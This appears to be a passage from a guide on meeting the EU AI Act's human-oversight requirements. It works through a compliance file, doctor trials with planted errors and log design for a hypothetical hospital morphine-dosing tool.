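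The standard addresses automation bias in two clauses, one on awareness and one on testing. If the testing clause is a requirement, a company that wants to follow the standard could not rely on a warning in the manual.

Other clauses deal with reaction time, overload, and the "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". The drafters evidently expect some systems to act too fast for anyone to step in, as an implanted heart device might. The draft also sorts oversight measures into continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and retrospective review, such as a pharmacist checking last month's blocked orders.

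No heading mentions removing options from the user. The nearest is "Technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs", which covers only remote biometric identification. Its title suggests that the clause is about withholding the AI's result until people have reviewed it, not about limiting what they may decide. The company therefore has no obvious heading under which to document a hidden dose.

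According to BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework. Part 3*, the draft isn't specific to any sector and is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The company will have to work out for itself what reaction time is adequate for morphine.

The international document ISO/IEC 42105, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), also gives all types of organisation guidance on controlling and monitoring AI. It was still under development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). A hospital may find it useful, but following it would not by itself create a presumption of conformity with the Act.

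### Checklists and trials

A checklist turns Article 14 into items an auditor can tick, such as whether there is a stop button and whether the overseer has had training. Langer and colleagues point out that such a list could keep growing, for example to specify the overseer's skills or the longest shift they may work. Punzi and colleagues recently developed a checklist for recruitment software with a bank's software and compliance teams, using guiding questions on Articles 9 to 15. The questions help a provider collect evidence, but Punzi and colleagues leave empirical evaluation to future work.

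The dosing tool could pass every item on the checklist because the "other dose" field works and every doctor has completed the training, even if most of them accept a wrong dose at three in the morning. The company has to watch doctors use the tool to find out whether they use the field when they should.

Langer and colleagues describe such a trial: people oversee the system for a set time while researchers record whether they notice bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. But trials take money and expertise in psychology or interface research, and results from one setting may not hold in another. Nobody has established how often to repeat them after a software update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding a trial where the answers are unclear. For the dosing tool, a trial seems hard to avoid, since a wrong dose can kill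 and paragraph 1 requires oversight to be effective.

They also warn that, without concrete standards, a company could later defend almost any arrangement as the best possible. The obvious protection is to write down the pass mark before the trial starts.

That pass mark needs two parts, one for how often the overseer misses bad outputs and one for how often they reject good ones. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer looks for signs of trouble and decides when they are strong enough to act on. Both kinds of error matter, because a doctor who rejected every suggestion would catch all the bad ones but make the tool worthless.

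Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three increasingly demanding levels of effective oversight. People may take over when the AI fails, catch its errors, or work with it so well that the pair outperforms either alone. Article 14(4) seems to require roughly the middle level, because it lists noticing faults and overriding outputs but not exceeding the AI's accuracy. The company should therefore not have to prove that doctors improve on the model overall.

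### A compliance file for Design C

Design C, the three-dose shortlist with an "other dose" field, gives the doctor the override in point (d), but the company still has to document why it built the screen this way and whether the override works. VDE notes that the provider's assessment of its oversight measures belongs in the technical documentation. The file below, including its figures, is an invented example.

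| Step in the file | Part of Article 14 it answers |
|---|---|
| 1. Risk entry and reason for the shortlist | Paragraphs 2 and 3 |
| 2. Who set the rule | Paragraph 3(a) |
| 3. What the screen tells the doctor | Points (a), (b) and (c) of paragraph 4 |
| 4. Route to an unlisted dose | Point (d) |
| 5. Stopping the tool and cancelling an order | Points (d) and (e) |
| 6. Instructions for use | Paragraph 3(b), points (a) and (c) |
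| 7. Logs of overrides | Points (a) and (b) |
| 8. User tests with planted errors | Paragraph 1, points (a) to (d) |
| 9. The hospital's tasks | Paragraph 3(b) |
| 10. Review after release | Paragraphs 1 and 2 |

In **Step 1**, the company needs to record two risks: an overdose in a patient with failing kidneys, and untreated pain when the shortlist leaves out the dose a patient needs. The company then explains why it keeps most doses off the first screen. The reason might be that a doctor who picks from a list cannot type 100 mg instead of 10 mg, and that earlier tests showed fewer such errors. If the only reason is a tidier screen, the company should not present the shortlist as a safety measure.

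The entry should also state how long anyone has to correct a mistake. If a nurse usually gives the injection 15 minutes after the order, a correction that takes 20 minutes comes too late.

In **Step 2**, the company records which decisions people made and which it left to the model. The company's medical director decided that the list would have three doses and set the score a dose needs to appear on it. The model picks the doses for each patient. The company also records in the file the director's name, the model version and who can change the settings. If hospital pharmacists may adjust the list, the company states which changes it has planned for, since a hospital that makes other changes might take on a provider's duties.

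### What the doctor sees and can do

**Step 3** covers what the screen shows the doctor about the missing doses. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three problems that can arise when someone monitors an AI: the information may be unavailable, the person may not notice it, or they may misread it. A line in grey type at the bottom of the screen makes the information available but does little to help the doctor notice it or read it correctly.

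The company might put this next to the three doses: "Other doses are possible. Kidney result from 02:10 today. In tests, this list left out the right dose for 5 in 100 patients." The company can check the age of the result and the rate of missing doses, but it should be careful about giving reasons why doses were left out. If a pharmacist's rule removed the higher doses because of the kidney result, the company can say so on the screen. If the model removed them, an explanation based on the kidney result may be only a guess at what the model did, and a doctor who believed it could be misled about when to trust the list.

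**Step 4** explains how a doctor orders a dose that isn't on the list. The "other dose" button sits beside the three suggestions and is the same size. The doctor types an amount, adds a short reason and sends the order without anyone else's approval. The company measures the time from the doctor's decision to leave the list until the order is sent, which must be no more than 30 seconds for 95% of orders. It tests this with both night-shift and senior doctors' permissions. In an emergency, the doctor can send the order first and add the reason later.

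**Step 5** is fairly simple for a tool that only suggests doses. The stop button closes the tool and opens the ordinary order form, with the patient's details filled in. The dose is left blank because keeping the model's dose would carry the suspected error into the safe state. The file must also cover orders that have already gone to the pharmacy. A cancel button should withdraw the order and confirm that the pharmacy has received the cancellation, within the 15-minute limit from Step 1. If the order has already reached the ward, the screen displays an instruction to phone the nurse. A pharmacist on call can switch the tool off for a whole ward if several doctors report the same fault.

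### Instructions for use and logs

Article 13 requires instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". They must cover the tool's purpose, accuracy and known limitations, the circumstances in which it may endanger patients, and the oversight measures. They must also explain, where relevant, how the hospital can collect and read the logs.

For **Step 6**, the company describes the shortlist, the "other dose" field and the stop button, and reports how often the shortlist omits the right dose for each main group of patients, including those with kidney failure. It also lists information the tool cannot take into account, such as drugs missing from the patient's record. A two-page summary for doctors is probably more useful than another chapter in the manual, provided the company checks that doctors understand it.

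The logs in **Step 7** have to let someone reconstruct a decision long afterward. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a user's post on a forum hosted by the European Commission, asks what a hospital could show six months after a clinician overrode a confident AI recommendation. The post mentions what the clinician saw, the confidence score, the model version and the surrounding information. It is one person's opinion, not official guidance, but the list is sensible. Article 26 requires hospitals to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

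A useful log entry might record that at 02:14 model version 4.2 offered doses of 10, 15 and 20 mg, using a kidney result that was six days old. It would also record that the doctor chose "other dose", entered 2.5 mg, gave the reason "kidneys worse since Monday" and took 19 seconds. The tool should log accepted suggestions in the same detail, because calculating an override rate requires counting both accepted and overridden suggestions.

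CEN-CENELEC's separate draft on logging, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has clauses on recording events that help deployers monitor a system and events used to monitor it after sale. The company will want its logs to serve both purposes. The company should also tell hospitals not to rank doctors by how often they override the tool, or doctors may start to accept doses they doubt.

### A test with planted errors

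For **Step 8**, the company recruits 40 doctors from hospitals that had no part in developing the tool. Half are junior doctors who work nights. Each doctor orders morphine for 30 simulated patients while phones ring and colleagues interrupt. The tool's advice is sound for 27 of them. The other three cases each contain a planted error: an overdose for someone with failing kidneys, a shortlist without the 60 mg that a cancer patient needs, and an ordinary-looking dose that is too high for a frail 88-year-old because the tool has read another patient's age.

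The company writes down its pass marks before the test. For each kind of error, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for the share of doctors who order a suitable dose must have a lower end of at least 80%. With 40 doctors, this means at least 37 must order a suitable dose. In the 1,080 orders where the advice is sound, doctors may replace it with an unsafe dose no more than 2% of the time.

| Planted error | Doctors who ordered a suitable dose | Lower end of interval | Result |
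|---|---|---|---|
| Overdose in kidney failure | 39 of 40 | 87% | Pass |
| Needed dose missing from the list | 37 of 40 | 80% | Pass |
| Another patient's age | 32 of 40 | 65% | Fail |

Doctors dealt correctly with 108 of the 120 planted errors (90%), but the tool failed its test on the error that looks most like normal advice. The company could respond by showing, beside each dose, the age and weight the model used. It would then repeat the test with 40 new doctors, because the first group now knows what to look for.

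The provider has to justify the 80% pass mark by the harm that missed errors would cause, because the Act gives no figure and the draft risk standard leaves acceptable risk levels to the provider. Suppose it expects ten ordinary-looking errors a year across all its hospitals. If doctors catch 80% of them, two patients a year still get too much morphine. That might be acceptable if such a dose usually makes a patient drowsy for a few hours and nurses are watching, but not if it usually kills.

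The test probably overstates how well doctors would catch the tool's errors in practice. These doctors met an error in every tenth order, and people who see errors that often tend to stay alert. On a real ward, a doctor might go months without seeing one. The company could plant fewer errors, but it would then need longer sessions or many more doctors. It should also have a second group treat the same patients using the ordinary order form, without the tool's advice. Otherwise it can't tell whether the tool misled the eight doctors who overdosed the 88-year-old or they would have ordered too much anyway.

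### The hospital's part and review after release

In **Step 9**, the company lists what the hospital must do for the oversight to work. The hospital must name and train the overseers, as Article 26 requires. It must also keep the ordinary order form available, have a pharmacist on call who can switch the tool off, and avoid productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of the AI's output. Gaube and colleagues identify such targets as a threat to oversight.

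The company should check that its customers can do these things. A small hospital may have no pharmacist at night, so someone else would need the power to switch the tool off. In the draft oversight standard, the clauses on measures for deployers include one titled "Limitations on residual risk", which suggests that the drafters want to limit how much risk a provider can leave for the hospital to manage.

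**Step 10** begins once hospitals start using the tool. The override rate is the easiest number to track, but it is easy to misread. If doctors override 300 of 10,000 suggestions, the model may be very good, or the doctors may have stopped checking. To find out which, a pharmacist reviews a random sample of 200 of the 9,700 accepted doses. If four are wrong, then about 190 of the accepted doses were probably wrong, and the override log would have shown none of these errors. The estimate has a wide margin of error because the sample is small.

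The file also sets out in advance what will trigger a closer look. One trigger might be a ward where doctors use "other dose" for more than 10% of orders in a month, which could mean the shortlist doesn't suit its patients. Others are a serious incident, a new group of patients and any change to the model. A new model needs another trial with 40 doctors, but a corrected spelling mistake doesn't. An update that shortens the list from three doses to one also needs a trial, because the doctors in the original test never used a screen with only one dose.
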